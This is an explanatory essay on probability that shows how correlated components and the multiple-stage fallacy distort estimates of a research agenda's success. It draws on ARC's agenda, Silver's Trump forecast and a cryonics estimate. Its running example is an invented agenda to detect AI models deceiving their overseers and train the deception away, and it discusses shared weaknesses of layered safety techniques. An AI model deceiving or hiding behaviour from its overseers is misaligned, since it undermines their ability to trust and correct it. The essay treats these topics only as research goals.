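# Estimating the chance that a research agenda succeeds when every part must work: correlated feasibility and the multiple-stage fallacy

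## Agendas that need every part to work, and what multiplying assumes

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Much of it belongs to research agendas, which set a goal and lay out the work that should lead to it. Some agendas produce benefits as each piece is completed. Others are conjunctive, meaning that the intended benefit arrives only if every one of several components succeeds. A component may be a method, a theorem, a tool or anything else that has to work. Anyone deciding whether to join or fund a conjunctive agenda needs a rough estimate of its chance of success, and a common method is to give each component a probability and multiply. Alignment researchers disagree about how far to trust the result.

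*A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* (2024) maps the research problems of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. It describes subproblems as combining conjunctively when researchers must solve all of them to solve the main problem, and disjunctively when solving any one is enough. An agenda can contain both kinds of link, and multiplying the subproblems' chances of success suits only the conjunctive kind.

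### Five components at 50% each

Take an invented agenda. A group wants to find out when a powerful AI model is deceiving the people who oversee it, and to train the deception away. The plan has five components:

1. a reading tool that turns the internals of a neural network into a description of what the network computes;
2. a theorem guaranteeing that the description leaves out nothing that bears on deception;
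3. a detector that flags deceptive behaviour from the description;
4. a training method that removes the flagged behaviour without teaching the model to hide it;
5. a speed-up that makes all this cheap enough to run on the largest models.

This example assumes that the group needs all five parts. Without the theorem, for instance, the detector could miss exactly the deception that matters, and without the speed-up, the method would be too slow to use on the models people worry about.

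A reviewer gives each of the agenda's five components a 50% chance of working. Multiplying those chances gives 1/32, or about 3.1%, which makes the agenda look close to hopeless.

The arithmetic is correct, but whether 3.1% is the chance that the agenda works depends on which of two quite different things the reviewer meant by writing 50% five times.

### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

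A marginal probability is the chance that one component succeeds, without assuming anything about the others. A conditional probability is the chance that it succeeds given that certain others have succeeded. The joint probability is the chance that they all succeed, and it is the relevant probability for a conjunctive agenda.

An exercise from Alex Tsun, in *Independence*, a chapter of probability notes used at the University of Washington, has all three in it. Contestants on a game show face elimination in each of two episodes. A quarter of them bribe the judges in both episodes and always stay on. The rest stay with probability 1/3 each time. Pick a contestant at random:

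- The marginal probability of surviving the first episode is 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3), which is 1/2. The marginal probability for the second episode is the same.
- The joint probability of surviving both is 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3 × 1/3), which is 1/3.
- The conditional probability of surviving the second episode, given survival in the first, is therefore 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3.

Multiplying the two marginal probabilities gives 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/3. That is the first marginal probability times the conditional probability of surviving the second episode given survival of the first. Both marginal probabilities are accurate, so the error comes entirely from using the second one in place of the conditional probability.

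### The rule that always holds

The general rule for the joint probability is the chain rule, which some textbooks call the multiplication rule. For three components:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The multiplication rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), so multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the rule for two events. For a third event, we can treat "A and B" as a single event and apply the rule again, and repeating this step extends it to any number of components. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture on the rule illustrates it with a branching tree, where the chance of reaching a particular leaf is the product of the chances of taking each branch on the way, given the branches already taken.

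The chain rule needs no assumption about how the components relate, so multiplying is not in itself a mistake. (If some early combination has zero probability, the later conditional probabilities are undefined, but the total is zero anyway.) If the reviewer meant the second 50% as the chance that the theorem works given that the reading tool works, the third as the chance that the detector works given that the tool and the theorem both work, and so on, then the reviewer's beliefs imply 3.1%.

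As Tsun points out, the rule works in any order, so "given" doesn't mean that one component comes before another in time. Five components have 120 possible orders. The group might build the detector before anyone proves the theorem, and the reviewer could still start from the theorem if that made the later judgements easier. Every order must produce the same overall probability, which gives the reviewer a quick way to check the estimates. Suppose the reading tool and the detector each have a marginal probability of 50%, and the reviewer puts the detector at 80% given the tool. The probability that both work is then 40%, so the reviewer must also put the tool at 80% given the detector. If the second 80% seems wrong, the reviewer needs to reconsider the first.

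### The shortcut, and the special case it needs

Conditional judgements are hard work. The fifth number in the example requires the reviewer to imagine a world in which four difficult things have already gone right, and then to ask how the speed-up looks from there. The easier course is to judge each component on its own and multiply those numbers instead:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B) × P(C)

The independence shortcut replaces every conditional probability in the chain rule with a marginal one. Two events are independent when learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other, so P(B given A) equals P(B). Tsun calls independence a special case and says the product of marginals is not correct in general.

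Some pairs of events can be treated as independent. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer gives the example of an observer who puts 52% on a party winning the next election and 50% on the trillionth digit of π being even, and who sees no connection between the two. Multiplying then gives a 26% chance of both.

Engineers have long used the same product to calculate the reliability of machines. A US military reliability handbook on the Naval Sea Systems Command's website traces the formula to the German team that developed the V-1 missile in the Second World War. If each element survives with probability 1/x, then n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x) to the power n. With x = 2 and n = 5, this gives the reviewer's 1/32. The formula is right for hardware when the parts fail independently, for example because each has its own manufacturing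 defects. The components of a research agenda often share a team and a theory, so independence is much harder to assume.

With more than two components, checking that each pair is independent is not enough to establish that all of them are. Suppose we toss two fair coins, and let A be heads on the first, B heads on the second, and C the event that the coins match. Each event has probability 1/2, and any two of them are independent. But if A and B both happen, C is certain, so all three happen together with probability 1/4, twice the 1/8 we get by multiplying their individual probabilities. Full independence, or mutual independence, requires the product formula to hold for every subset of the events. For five components, that means ten pairs, ten triples, five sets of four and the complete set, or 26 conditions in all. Strictly, multiplying the five probabilities gives the right answer as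 long as the last condition holds. But it would be an odd coincidence for the formula to hold for the complete set and fail for smaller ones, and a reviewer would have no particular reason to expect it.

The 3.1% total is right if the five numbers were already conditional, or if they were marginal and the components are independent. A score sheet with a separate row for each component's chance of working collects marginal numbers, so anyone who multiplies them is assuming independence, perhaps without realizing it. When success in one component makes success in the others more likely, the true total is higher than the product. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists this mistake first among the errors behind the fallacy, which is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for reaching misleadingly low probabilities by multiplying stages.

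### What a 50% can stand for

Even a reviewer who gets the conditioning right may be running different questions together in each number.

One question is whether the component is possible at all. The theorem in the example might be false, in which case no amount of talent or money will prove it. The reviewer can give the theorem a probability even though it is already either true or false. Winer treats such a probability as subjective, the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power, and the trillionth digit of π gets 50% in the same sense.

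Whether this team will finish in time is a separate question, since even a true theorem can take thirty years to prove. For alignment work, the deadline is usually the arrival of AI systems so powerful that the result is either urgently needed or too late to help.

By the chain rule, the chance that a component succeeds is the chance that it is possible times the chance that the team manages it in time given that it is possible. An estimate of about 50% could come from a 90% chance that the component is possible and a 55% chance that the team then manages it in time, or the reverse. With five independent components, the chance that all of them succeed is about 3% either way. In the first case, the chance that all five are possible is 59%, so the team is the bottleneck, and more people or an earlier start could help a great deal. In the second case, that chance is only 5%, so it makes sense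 to look for a quick disproof of the component least likely to be possible before hiring anybody.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), a post on rejoining the organisation as executive director, Paul Christiano gives separate estimates for three claims about its research agenda. ARC wants to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks, which derive a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for all computational phenomena, but he gives less than even odds that finding them for neural networks is tractable. He puts the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its labour obsolete at about 10%. A reader who saw only the first estimate would think the agenda far more promising than one who saw only the last.

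The estimate also depends on whether the list of components is right, which more careful work on the individual numbers can't settle. The reviewer's product doubles to 6.3% if the invented group turns out not to need the theorem, and halves to 1.6% if the plan has a sixth component, also at 50%, that nobody thought of. Winer's list for ARC has four ingredients that the plan needs and a fifth marked optional, so a scorer who multiplied all five would lower the estimate for something the agenda may not need.

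Lists also change as the research moves. In 2024 ARC counted "capacity allocation" among its subproblems: how to spend a limited budget of explanation on the behaviours that could be catastrophic and skip the trivia. A former ARC researcher, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), thought that solving it was crucial for explaining anything interesting, and that it looked extremely hard. A careful scorer in 2025 might well have given it a row of its own and a low number. In 2026 a reply to that post, by someone who had by then returned to ARC, reported that the plan had become more concrete and no longer seemed to need anything like it for finding explanations, though a related question survives about which facts to learn from the training data. If that is right, the 2025 number belonged to a component the agenda did not have. (If it is wrong, the 2026 list is one short.)

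### Why the total matters

Suppose a funder values the full payoff of the five-component agenda at $20 million and can pay for the work with a $2 million grant. The grant breaks even at a 10% chance of success. At a 3.1% chance, the expected return is about $620,000, and the funder should decline. At 30%, the expected return is $6 million, and declining would be a serious mistake.

If five components each have a 50% chance of working and are independent, the chance that all five work is about 3%. If the first has a 50% chance and each of the other four has an 88% chance given that the earlier ones work, the chance that all five work rises to 30%. Each component can still have a 50% chance on its own, so a reviewer who is right about every component can be wrong about the agenda by a factor of ten.

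Researchers do act on totals in this range. Christiano's 10% is a direct estimate of the probability of the whole outcome, while the reviewer's 3.1% is a staged estimate, the product of a list of probabilities. Counting some smaller routes to impact as well, Christiano expects ARC's work over the next few years to cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%, and considers that an exceptional opportunity. If the chance of success were 1%, the main part of that benefit would be a tenth as large. *The Plan*, an older overview of one alignment researcher's priorities, puts the chance of its plan working in time at better than 50/50. Its first step is to sort out the basic confusions about agency, its second is to build an AI that learns human values, and its third is only an ellipsis. Anyone who multiplied separate estimates for these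 steps would have to be very confident about each one to reach that figure.

All of these figures are estimates of the chance of the full payoff. A good detector might be worth having even if the theorem fails, but the joint probability does not measure that value.

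## How correlation between the parts changes the total

Suppose the reviewer is right that each of the five components in the invented deception agenda has a 50% chance of working, but knows nothing about how they relate. The chance that all five work could then be anything from 0% to 50%. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 3.1%, near the bottom of that range.

### The limits that marginals set

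All five components can't work more often than the least likely of them does, so the joint probability is at most the smallest marginal. For the lower limit, it is easier to count failures. The chance that at least one component fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances of failure, and it equals that sum when no two failures ever happen together. Subtracting the sum from 1 gives the smallest possible chance that everything works, or zero if the sum is more than 1. For n components with marginal probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

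max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, who proved in 1935 that they are the tightest possible without information about how the events depend on each other. George Boole knew the version for two events in 1854, according to *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004).

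Five marginals of 50% add up to 2.5, which is less than 4, so the lower limit is zero. The total is 0% if, for example, two of the components can never both work. It is 50% if a single unknown fact decides whether all five work or none do. Five marginals of 90% add up to 4.5, so the total lies between 50% and 90%. Multiplying them gives 59%. The total falls to 50% if no two components can fail together, because the five 10% chances of failure then add up to a 50% chance that one of them fails.

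Ferson and colleagues, writing for engineers who estimate the risk of accidents, complain that analysts routinely assume independence when they have no evidence about dependence either way. They point out that missing evidence doesn't justify the assumption. Knowing only the direction of the dependence narrows the range of possible answers. If two components each have a probability of 50%, their joint probability is between 0% and 50% if the reviewer knows nothing more, between 25% and 50% if the dependence can only be positive, and between 0% and 25% if it can only be negative. The product, 25%, is the lowest possible value under positive dependence and the highest under negative dependence. It is a good best guess only if the reviewer thinks the dependence is absent or equally likely to go either way.

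### One fact that bears on every part

Components have correlated feasibility when the success of one makes the success of another more likely (positive correlation) or less likely (negative correlation). Positive correlation often comes from a shared cause, a fact that affects several components at once.

In a simple model of a shared cause, there is a 50% chance that the agenda's problem is tractable. Each component has a 90% chance of working if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. In either case, the components succeed or fail independently of each other.

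Each marginal probability is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1, which is 50%, so the reviewer's score sheet looks exactly as it did before. But the chance that all five work is now:

½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ = 29.5%

Nearly all of this comes from the first term. The problem has to be tractable, and then five likely things have to go right.

The chain rule gives the same number and shows why the simple product is too low. The first component has a 50% chance of working. If it works, the probability that the problem is tractable rises from 50% to 90%, so the second component's chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. After two successes, the probability that the problem is tractable is 98.8%, and the remaining three components have chances of 89.0%, 89.9% and 90.0%, each assuming the earlier ones worked. Multiplying all five chances gives 29.5%. Most of the uncertainty is about whether the problem is tractable,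 and multiplying the marginals counts that uncertainty five times.

The 90% and 10% figures may seem to exaggerate how much one fact can matter, so the table below repeats the model with milder and stronger versions of the shared cause. In every row, each component's marginal probability of success is 50%. The correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with each component scored 1 for success and 0 for failure.

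| Each part's chance if the problem is tractable | Each part's chance if it isn't | Correlation between any two parts | Chance that all five work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 3.1% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.04 | 4.4% |
| 70% | 30% | 0.16 | 8.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.36 | 16.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.64 | 29.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 50% |

A correlation of 0.16 would look weak in most contexts, yet it nearly triples the total. At 0.36 the total is already past the 10% at which the grant in the previous section breaks even. (All of this concerns the components themselves. A reviewer whose guesses all lean the same way makes a separate kind of error.)

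A shared cause matters more when there are more components. With the 90% and 10% figures, two components have a joint probability of 41%, compared with a product of 25%. For ten components, the joint probability is 17% and the product is 0.1%.

### An unknown common rate

Problems are rarely just tractable or intractable, and difficulty usually comes in degrees. So suppose instead that all five components share one success rate, r, and that the reviewer has no idea what it is and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average rate is still 50%, and so is each marginal. For a given r, all five components succeed with probability r⁵. Averaging over r gives:

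∫₀¹ r⁵ dr = 1/6, or about 16.7%

The chain rule agrees:

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 = 1/6

These fractions come from Laplace's rule of succession. For someone who starts with no idea of the success rate, the probability that the next attempt succeeds after s successes in s attempts is (s + 1)/(s + 2). When the fractions are multiplied, each numerator cancels the previous denominator, so the probability that all n components work is 1/(n + 1). For ten components that is 9.1%, almost a hundred times the independent product.

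Both models put the total above the product, and any other uncertainty about a common rate does the same. Let R be the unknown rate, let p be its average, and let the n components be independent once R is known. Then:

1. P(all n succeed) = E[Rⁿ], where E means the average over the possible values of R.
2. Rⁿ is a convex function of R between 0 and 1, so by Jensen's inequality E[Rⁿ] ≥ (E[R])ⁿ = pⁿ.

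Rⁿ is convex, meaning its curve bends upwards, so when R is spread out around its average, the high values add more to the average of Rⁿ than the low values take away. With two components, the gap between the true total and the product is exactly the variance of R. In the 90% and 10% model, the variance is 0.16, which is the difference between 41% and 25%.

With two or more components, the two sides are equal only if R has no spread. So multiplying five marginals of 50% is correct in this model only if the reviewer is certain that the common rate is 50%. A reviewer who has no idea whether the components will work could also write 50% five times, but without that certainty.

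The proof assumes that the components share a single rate. The conclusion also holds for components with different rates, as long as whatever raises one rate raises the others or leaves them unchanged. It can fail when a condition that helps one component hurts another.

An extreme case of a shared cause is a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. If someone draws 100 beans, each has a 1/3 chance of being blue. The chance that all 100 are blue is also 1/3, because once the first bean is blue, the conditional probability for each of the other 99 is 1. This is the highest chance that the Fréchet bounds allow. Multiplying the 100 individual probabilities, as if the draws were independent, would give about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸. Research components are rarely this strongly correlated, since each can also fail for reasons of its own.

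### Where shared causes come from

The components of the deception agenda could tend to succeed or fail together for several reasons. One is that the theorem, the detector and the training method all assume that a description of what the network computes is the right thing to work from. If that assumption is wrong, all three are less likely to work. Another is that several components depend on how neural networks work. If the networks' computations break up into separate, meaningful pieces, the reading tool should be easier to build, the detector will have less to search through, and the descriptions may be short enough for the speed-up to be feasible.

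The same team may work on every part, with the same strengths and blind spots. AI help with mathematics, if it is good enough and arrives before the deadline, could also raise the chances of both the theorem and the speed-up, which needs new algorithms.

Some parts depend on each other by design. The detector reads the tool's descriptions, so it may not be able to work unless the tool does. In that case, the chance that both work is the chance that the detector works. A reviewer who gives each a marginal probability of 50% should put the chance that both work at 50%, not 25%.

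*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) shows the same effect in systems that use language models in two stages, first to classify network traffic and then to identify the specific attack. When the first stage's category determined which labels the second could choose from, the correlation between the stages' errors was close to 1 because of how the labels nested. When the second task was properly separate, the correlation averaged 0.30 and ranged from about zero on one dataset to 0.58 on another.

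Li also tested the source of the remaining correlation by comparing stages that used the same model with stages that used different ones. The correlation appeared to come from traffic samples that were hard for both stages, rather than from a shared model. If research works similarly, giving the detector to a second team would remove the correlation caused by the first team's blind spots, but not any correlation caused by the problem itself.

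Software engineers have run into this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately in the hope that their mistakes won't coincide. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested the approach on a million test cases, using 48 versions written by AI coding agents with various models and programming languages. There were 429 cases of versions failing together, compared with the roughly 115 expected if they had failed independently.

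*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) describes the usual explanation, the Eckhardt–Lee model, in which teams that never speak to each other still find the same cases difficult. The mathematics is the same as in the earlier argument about an unknown common rate, with test cases of varying difficulty in place of possible states of the world.

None of these figures is an estimate for a research agenda. Programs written to do the same job are more likely to fail together than a theorem and a speed-up are. Li's two stages are a closer comparison because they do different jobs, but they still process the same piece of traffic. The more basic problem is that a research agenda runs only once, so the reviewer can't count failures over a million cases, as a programmer can, and has to judge the correlation from its likely causes.

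### When one success makes another less likely

Components can be negatively correlated when they depend on opposite assumptions. Suppose the theorem is easier to prove if each behaviour is spread evenly through the whole network, because broad statistical arguments then apply. The training method is easier to develop if each behaviour is confined to a few places, because training can then change it without disturbing the rest. Suppose also that the two possibilities are equally likely, and that each component has an 80% chance of success when its own assumption holds and a 20% chance when it doesn't.

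Two of the five components each have a 50% chance of working overall, but how networks turn out determines which one has an 80% chance and which has a 20% chance. The chance that both work is therefore 16%, lower than the 25% you get by multiplying their overall chances. If the other three components are independent, with a 50% chance each, the whole agenda has a 2.0% chance of success rather than 3.1%.

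Real alignment techniques can also rest on conflicting assumptions. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that several popular techniques suit the usual way of building models today, in which a model acquires most of its abilities before it undergoes alignment training. Others assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process. One of these is debate, which trains AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. An agenda that needed a technique of each kind would depend on researchers finding a way to reconcile them.

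Components can also compete for staff, time or computing power, which can make the product of their probabilities badly wrong. Suppose the group can properly staff only three of its five components, and the reviewer can't tell which three it will choose. A staffed component has an 80% chance of working and an unstaffed one has a 5% chance. Each component has a three-in-five chance of getting staff, so its marginal probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 50%. Multiplying the five marginal probabilities gives about 3.1%. But two components will always be unstaffed, so the chance that all five work is 0.8³ × 0.05², or about 0.13%, and the product is about 24 times too high.

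Several components can't all be strongly negatively correlated with each other. Five components at 50% can all be perfectly positively correlated, but their pairwise correlations can't all be below −0.2. The number of successes averages 2.5 and has to be a whole number, so it must vary at least a little, and stronger negative correlations would leave too little variation. In the staffing example, a correlation of only about −0.14 between any two components was enough to eliminate almost all of the total.

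In percentage points, though, the product can understate the total by much more than it can overstate it. For five components with a 50% chance each, the product can be at most 3.1 points too high but almost 47 points too low. At 90% each, it can be up to 9 points too high or 31 points too low.

The same fact can be a reason to adjust the estimate up or down. A small, excellent team raises the chances of everything it works on but also has to divide its time, so knowing that the parts share a team doesn't tell the reviewer which way to adjust.

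### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

Pairwise correlations do not determine the chance that all five components work, even if a reviewer estimates one for each of the ten pairs.

In the earlier example with two fair coins, the three events (heads on the first, heads on the second, and the coins matching) all happened together with probability 1/4. If the third event is instead that the coins differ, each event still has probability 1/2 and each pair is still independent, but all three can never happen together. Two three-part agendas could therefore have the same probability for each part and zero correlation between every pair, yet one would have a 25% chance of success and the other none.

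If five components each have a 50% chance of success and every pair is independent, the chance that all five succeed can be anything from zero to 1/6. The upper limit follows from a formula in Berend, Ernst and colleagues (2024), *Exact expressions for the maximal probability that all k-wise independent bits are 1*. One way to reach it is for all five to succeed with probability 1/6, and for exactly two, chosen at random, to succeed otherwise. Any given pair then succeeds with probability 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/4, as if all the components were independent, but the chance that all five succeed is more than five times the product of their probabilities. The model with an unknown common rate also gives 1/6, but there every pair has a correlation of 1/3.

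Information about pairs is much more useful when the components are likely to work. At 90% each, the marginals alone allow a total from 50% to 90%. If every pair is independent, the formula from Berend and colleagues lowers the upper limit to 60%, and *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) gives a result that raises the lower limit to 54%. A reviewer with good reason to think that all the pairs were independent could therefore use the 59% product without much worry. At 50% each, the range would start at zero even if the reviewer knew that every pair was independent.

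Even when every pair of components is positively correlated, the chance that all of them succeed can be lower than the product of their individual chances. Suppose three components behave like the events with the differing coins with probability 90%, and with probability 10% a single coin toss decides whether all three succeed or all three fail. Each component still has a 50% chance of success. Any two succeed together with probability 27.5%, which is more than 25%, so every pair is positively correlated. But all three succeed with probability 5%, well under the product of 12.5%.

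Li proves that for three or more stages, pairwise information can't determine the chance that at least one fails, and so can't determine the chance that they all succeed. Five stages, for example, can succeed or fail in 32 combinations. The probabilities of these combinations must add up to 1, so we need 31 of them to know the full set, but the five individual probabilities and ten pairwise ones give us only 15 numbers.

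The reviewer doesn't need to estimate all 31 numbers. The chain rule requires only five conditional probabilities, and the reviewer can also use a model of the shared cause to fill in missing numbers by assumption. But knowing the detector's chance of success given the reading tool, and its chance given the theorem, isn't enough to calculate its chance given both.

### When any one part would do

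Everything so far has been about agendas that need all their parts. If any one part would be enough, the effect of correlation reverses.

Suppose the five components are alternative methods, and the group needs only one to work. If they are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one works is 31/32, or 96.9%. With the shared cause that gives each method a 90% chance in one case and 10% in the other, that chance falls to 70.5%, because the shared cause also makes all five more likely to fail together. Jensen's inequality applies to the failure rate as it did to the success rate.

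Negative correlation helps when only one part has to work. The theorem and the training method with opposite assumptions had only a 16% chance of both working, but the chance that at least one works is 84%, compared with 75% under independence. Engineers sometimes aim for this. As *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* explains, if teams have to use different methods, their programs can do better together than independent ones would.

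Now suppose the group again needs all five components, but develops a second training method as a backup for the first. If the components and the backup each have an independent 50% chance of working, the backup raises the agenda's chance of success by half, from 3.1% to 4.7%. With the shared cause, it raises the chance by only a tenth, from 29.5% to 32.5%, because when the other four components work, the first training method usually works too.

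For AI safety as a whole, redundant methods may matter more than any single agenda, because developers increasingly rely on several layers of protection. Dung and Mai imagine ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, where a disaster requires all ten to fail. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai also compared seven real techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, and judged that the three easiest to adopt share almost all of their weaknesses. Those judgements are theoretical and, by their own account, highly uncertain. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails more often, as long as it fails in different circumstances from the rest.

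## The multiple-stage fallacy: what was charged and what was answered

An election forecast prompted the best-known attack on staged estimates. In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the news site FiveThirtyEight, published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2%. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through, which Arbital gives as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, and six 50% chances multiply to 1/64, or about 1.6%.

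By March 2016 Trump had got through four of the six. Silver's reasoning left two stages at 50%, and so a chance of 25% at most. On prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, prices implied 74%. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and posed some of the early problems in AI alignment, wrote a Facebook post about the gap. He called the mistake behind it the multiple-stage fallacy. (His earlier name for it was the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone, and Yudkowsky's complaint was that people invoke it to make arbitrary events look improbable.)

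### What the March prices showed

The 74% doesn't prove that 2% was a bad estimate in August. By the chain rule, a 74% chance of passing the last two stages still gives a total of 1.6% if the chance of passing the first four was 2.1%. The market price conflicts instead with the 50% estimates for each of the last two stages. Arbital makes the same distinction, saying that the low initial estimate may have been reasonable and that the error was more likely in Silver's estimates of Trump's chances once he had passed the first four stages.

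Even the conflict between 25% and 74% is milder than it looks. Trump could have got through four stages narrowly or by landslides, and the 25% was an average over all of those cases. If that average was right, his chance would have reached 74% or more in at most about a third of them, since 25/74 is 34%. A forecaster with accurate numbers could have written 25% in August and seen 74% in March without being very unlucky.

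Silver revised his estimate slowly as the race went on. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that in December he added a note that the most difficult hurdles were still to come. Morris (2016) reports in Fortune that Silver was still at 12 or 13% in early January. Four stages at 50% would have given 6%, so by then he had moved away from his original numbers, but not far.

The MetaFilter thread *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver as writing, after Trump had won, that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". If the last two stages have a combined probability of 74%, a starting estimate of 10% to 15% requires the first four to average between 61% and 67% each, and none of these numbers would have looked strange in August.

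A rival explanation for the miss has little to do with multiplying. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed with Silver's admission that he had never built a real statistical model. Wang thought the data had pointed to Trump for a long time and that Silver had gone beyond them. If so, the six 50% estimates were a pundit's guesses, and a single guess at the whole outcome might have been just as bad.

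### The three errors

Yudkowsky lists three things that usually go wrong:

1. People multiply marginal probabilities where they need conditional ones. Those who know better still update too little when they imagine the earlier stages going well.
2. They overlook other routes to the outcome, so that not every listed stage has to happen.
3. They give middling numbers to each stage, so a long enough list drives any total towards zero.

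The last two concern the choice of stages. The first would arise even with a perfect list, and Yudkowsky puts it "first and foremost".

He guesses that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring. The chain rule instead requires estimating Trump's chances of collecting them given that he has already beaten the field in the early states and everyone has had to revise their opinion of him.

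The outcomes of Silver's stages shared a cause. Business Insider describes his early scepticism as following the theory in *The Party Decides*, a book he was rereading by January. The theory holds that a nominee must be electable and believe in the party's positions. This implied trouble for Trump at every stage, so if the theory was wrong, or the Republican Party no longer worked as it assumed, his chances were better at all of them. Each stage he survived was evidence against the theory and should have raised the estimates for the remaining stages.

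### Why imagining a success isn't enough

A forecaster who multiplies marginal probabilities can fix the mistake by estimating each stage's probability given that the earlier stages succeeded, but Yudkowsky doubts that this helps much. *Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017) presents an invented conversation between Yudkowsky in 2010, who is writing a Harry Potter fan novel, and a sceptic named Pat Modesto. Pat gives an 80% chance that Yudkowsky stays enthusiastic, 50% that he writes fast enough, 25% that the story comes out as good as the one in his head, and 50% that he learns quickly enough on the way, and multiplies these to get a 5% chance of success. Yudkowsky objects that writing speed depends on enthusiasm. Pat offers to estimate the probability of speed *given* enthusiasm, and Yudkowsky replies that the same number would have come out, because Pat would still have picked something low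 that sounded reasonable.

Experiments give some support to a weaker version of this claim. In theory, people should give A the same probability when supposing B as they do after learning B. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, compared the two in three experiments and found substantial differences, with supposing B changing people's judgement of A less than learning it did. Supposing B still had some effect, so the experiments don't show that rewording the question is useless. The difference alone also doesn't show which judgement is closer to the truth, since people may overreact to news.

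Small underestimates at each step compound. In the shared-cause model of the deception agenda, the correct conditional chances were 50%, 82%, 89.0%, 89.9% and 90.0%, which multiply to 29.5%. Suppose the reviewer follows the chain rule and conditions each estimate on the earlier successes, but moves only half as far from 50% as those successes warrant. The estimates are then 50%, 66%, 69.5%, 69.9% and 70.0%, which multiply to 11%, too low by a factor of 2.6.

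Yudkowsky only guesses at why people adjust their estimates too little when they imagine a success ("Some sort of reverse hindsight bias or something?"). A good part of the reason may be that an imagined success doesn't come with an explanation. When Trump won New Hampshire, anyone could look up who had voted for him and why. A forecaster who only imagines the win has to invent the reasons, and it is easiest to keep the old picture of the world and treat the win as luck. In *Hero Licensing*, Pat regards the novel's success as a 1,000-to-1 lottery ticket. Yudkowsky replies that if the novel did succeed, Pat should suspect the method that produced those odds. Pat agrees but sees no reason to change the odds now.

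*Multiple stages of fallacy*, a 2023 LessWrong post, adds a social version of the problem. People often make staged estimates because somebody disagrees with them. If the early stages turn out as the other person expected, that is evidence for the other person's overall view, which the forecaster may not understand well enough to reason from. The post claims that staged estimates are systematically too low, and gives 75% confidence that its claims are largely correct.

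### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of a blog post about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, Kaufman (2011) wanted to decide whether to sign up for about $300 a year. Acquaintances had guessed the chance of revival at anything from 1 in 2 to less than 1 in a million, without giving reasons. Kaufman would have paid up to $10,000 a year for certain revival, so the break-even chance was about 1 in 33. The post lists 31 ways to fail, including botched paperwork, the collapse of society and nobody wanting to run the revived mind on a computer. It assigns each a probability and multiplies the chances of avoiding them.

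About a year later, in *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, Kaufman cut the list to 24 and put it to a group on a bus. Six people, including Kaufman, gave answers, and each settled on a number before hearing the others'. Their estimates of the chance of revival ranged from 65% to Kaufman's 1 in 1,500. They disagreed most about whether today's freezing process preserves enough of the brain. Kaufman put the chance that it doesn't at 95%, partly on the word of a neuroscientist who had commented online, while the other five put it between 0% and 60%.

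Yudkowsky called the 2011 post an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. He said it made the first two errors at great length and invited the third.

On the plain charge of multiplying marginals, he was wrong. A footnote in the original post explains that every number assumes the earlier failures on the list haven't happened. The chance of the cryonics company going out of business, for instance, is the chance that it does so although society is still standing. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) points to the footnote and answers the rest of the charge item by item:

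- It is hard to absorb an imagined success fully, and this is a real reason to trust such estimates less. Kaufman had tried, for example by giving a low chance to simulation being too expensive, since a world that had got that far would have very cheap computers.
- The alternative routes that people had proposed were too unlikely to matter.
- The first version did have too many catch-all "other" categories, which together came to a 75% chance of failure. The later version fixed this.
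- The scepticism wasn't motivated. Kaufman had set the threshold before building the model and would have signed up if the answer had cleared it.

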